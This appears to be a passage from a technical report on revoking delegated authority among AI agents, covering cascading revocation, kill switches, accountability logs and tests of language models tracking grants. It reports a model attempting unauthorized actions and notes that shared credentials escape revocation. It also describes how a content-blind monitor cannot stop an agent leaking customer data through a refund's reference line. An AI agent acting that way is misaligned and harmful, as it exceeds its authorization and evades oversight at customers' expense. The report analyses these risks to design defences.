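A subagent may exist for only a few minutes. If only the grantor can revoke a grant, and S1 authorizes T and then shuts down, nobody can revoke just that grant. Mia could revoke O with a cascade, but this would also stop S2.

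In UCAN, a system of delegated credentials, anyone earlier in a chain can invalidate a later delegation as part of that chain. Mia or O could therefore cancel S1's grant to T without affecting S2 or T's grant from P. AIAM-1 lets policy determine who can revoke a grant, so an organization can authorize its security staff to revoke any grant. That would help if O had shut down too and Mia was away.

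Ratify's *Revocation*, a documentation page for another credential protocol, describes a design in which each issuer signs a list of the certificates it has revoked. A service that checks T's certificate needs current lists from every issuer in the chain. After S1 shuts down, nobody can sign a new list for it unless somebody kept its key. Its last list eventually expires, after an hour in Ratify's example, and services should then reject the certificate that S1 issued to T. S1's shutdown therefore works like a delayed revocation. This is appropriate if the task is finished, but T would also lose the certificate if S1 had merely crashed.

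When more parties can revoke authority, more of them can misuse that power. The 1997 rule for denials lets any holder of the grant option deny anyone but the owner, so a hijacked O could deny P and stop Mia's invoices. UCAN's rule would prevent this because O isn't part of P's chain.

AEGIS calls the kill switch a high-value target, because an attacker who activates it can stop legitimate agents. It recommends that a senior person confirm the command. But AIAM-1 forbids any delay in activating the kill switch, and waiting for a senior person who may be asleep could cause one. One solution would be to let security staff, or anyone earlier in the chain, suspend O immediately, and to require confirmation only for permanent revocation.

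### Ratify's refusal to revoke everything

Ratify deliberately has no command that revokes everything a person has issued. In the documentation's example, such a command would let a typing error by Alice stop 10,000 customer agents. Alice can revoke only one certificate at a time, so an application that needs to revoke them all has to list them and revoke each one.

This protects Alice if she issued all 10,000 certificates herself. It doesn't help if the agents got their authority through one orchestrator, because revoking the orchestrator's certificate already invalidates everything below it. If Mia had 10,000 subagents under O, a single mistaken command would stop them all. Sato presents the same effect as an advantage, because the person revoking doesn't have to list the whole tree.

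Leaving out the command also causes a problem in an emergency. If somebody steals Mia's key, the thief can issue certificates that Mia has never seen and therefore can't list. AIAM-1's kill switch can stop every agent acting for one person, which would cover these certificates but also stop P and the invoices. A confirmation step that showed the number of affected agents would guard against honest mistakes more directly than leaving out the command. An application that revokes everything on the list recreates the dangerous command anyway, possibly without such a step.

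### Who answers for a reissued grant?

After a non-cascading revocation, Mia becomes the recorded grantor of rights that O chose to give S1 and S2. Under AIAM-1, the person or organization at the top of a chain is accountable for everything that happens in it, so Mia is responsible for S2's refunds both before and after the revocation.

Bucci and colleagues explain that responsibility has to end with a person or institution because nobody can usefully sanction an agent. They also warn that records can disappear when short-lived agents shut down. The system may therefore have no record of O's part in choosing S2 unless it keeps the kind of log that Bertino and colleagues suggested.

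The problem is worse if a security officer revokes O without a cascade, because the officer would appear to have authorized S1 and S2 despite only trying to stop O. The log should therefore show that O chose the subagents, that the officer let them continue, and that Mia remains responsible for them. AIAM-1 requires a record of the full chain for every action, but it has no rule for adopting another agent's grants.

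### Tests with language models

System R's designers recognized that a list of who currently has access can't show who should keep it after a revocation. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a system must store. In their setup, the agents form a row and each authorizes the next. Any agent can also authorize others further along the row. These extra grants don't change who has access now, but each could affect who keeps it after later revocations. With five agents, as in Mia's case, there are ten possible extra grants, so a system that stores only who can reach whom would store at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of grants identically.

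The team then tested whether language models could make the right decision after a revocation. Each test had two versions with the same revocation, question and current permissions, but opposite correct answers. A model had to get both right.

| Model | What it received | Pairs with both answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four open-weight models | A short extract of the history | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
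| The same four | The extract and a trusted decision to allow or deny | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 | A short extract | 0 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 | The full history | 30 of 32 |

The failures with short extracts provide little evidence about the models' reasoning. In GPT-5.6's test, the extracts for the two versions were identical, so a model could only have answered both correctly by guessing.

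In a more informative test, two models, Qwen and Gemma, had to keep their own notes in limited space as grants and revocations arrived. Using these notes, they got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right, compared with 94 and 88 when they received the exact records, which would have fitted in the same space. In the cases with a cascade, Gemma's notes sometimes kept a grant but left out the earlier grant it depended on. An orchestrator that tracks its subagents' rights in its own memory could therefore easily cut off the wrong agent.

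Choi and colleagues also compared a system that executed whatever Qwen proposed with one that checked each action against a trusted record. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 runs with each system. The first system carried out all eight, and the second carried out none.

These tests support keeping the grant records outside the model. They don't show whether cascading is a better default, because they didn't measure how much useful work each rule interrupts. Liu and colleagues didn't measure this either; their replays tested whether the right agents kept their authority. A useful experiment would run Mia's returns process with real agents, revoke O at random moments under each rule, and count the unfinished refunds and the unauthorized ones.

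### Where every rule stops

All of these rules act on recorded grants. If S1 has shared its own credential with T, the record has no grant to T to revoke, and T's access through S1 lasts as long as that credential does. If T has also given S1 a copy of the credential T got from P, S1 can keep updating the database after Mia revokes O, and the log will record T as working for P.

An agent can also do harm with a right it is supposed to have. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which combines narrowed rights with cascading revocation, proves that if an agent may send data to a destination outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak. In Mia's case, S2 could put customers' details into the reference line of a refund. Revoking O would prevent the next payment, but it would not recover the details or the money already sent.
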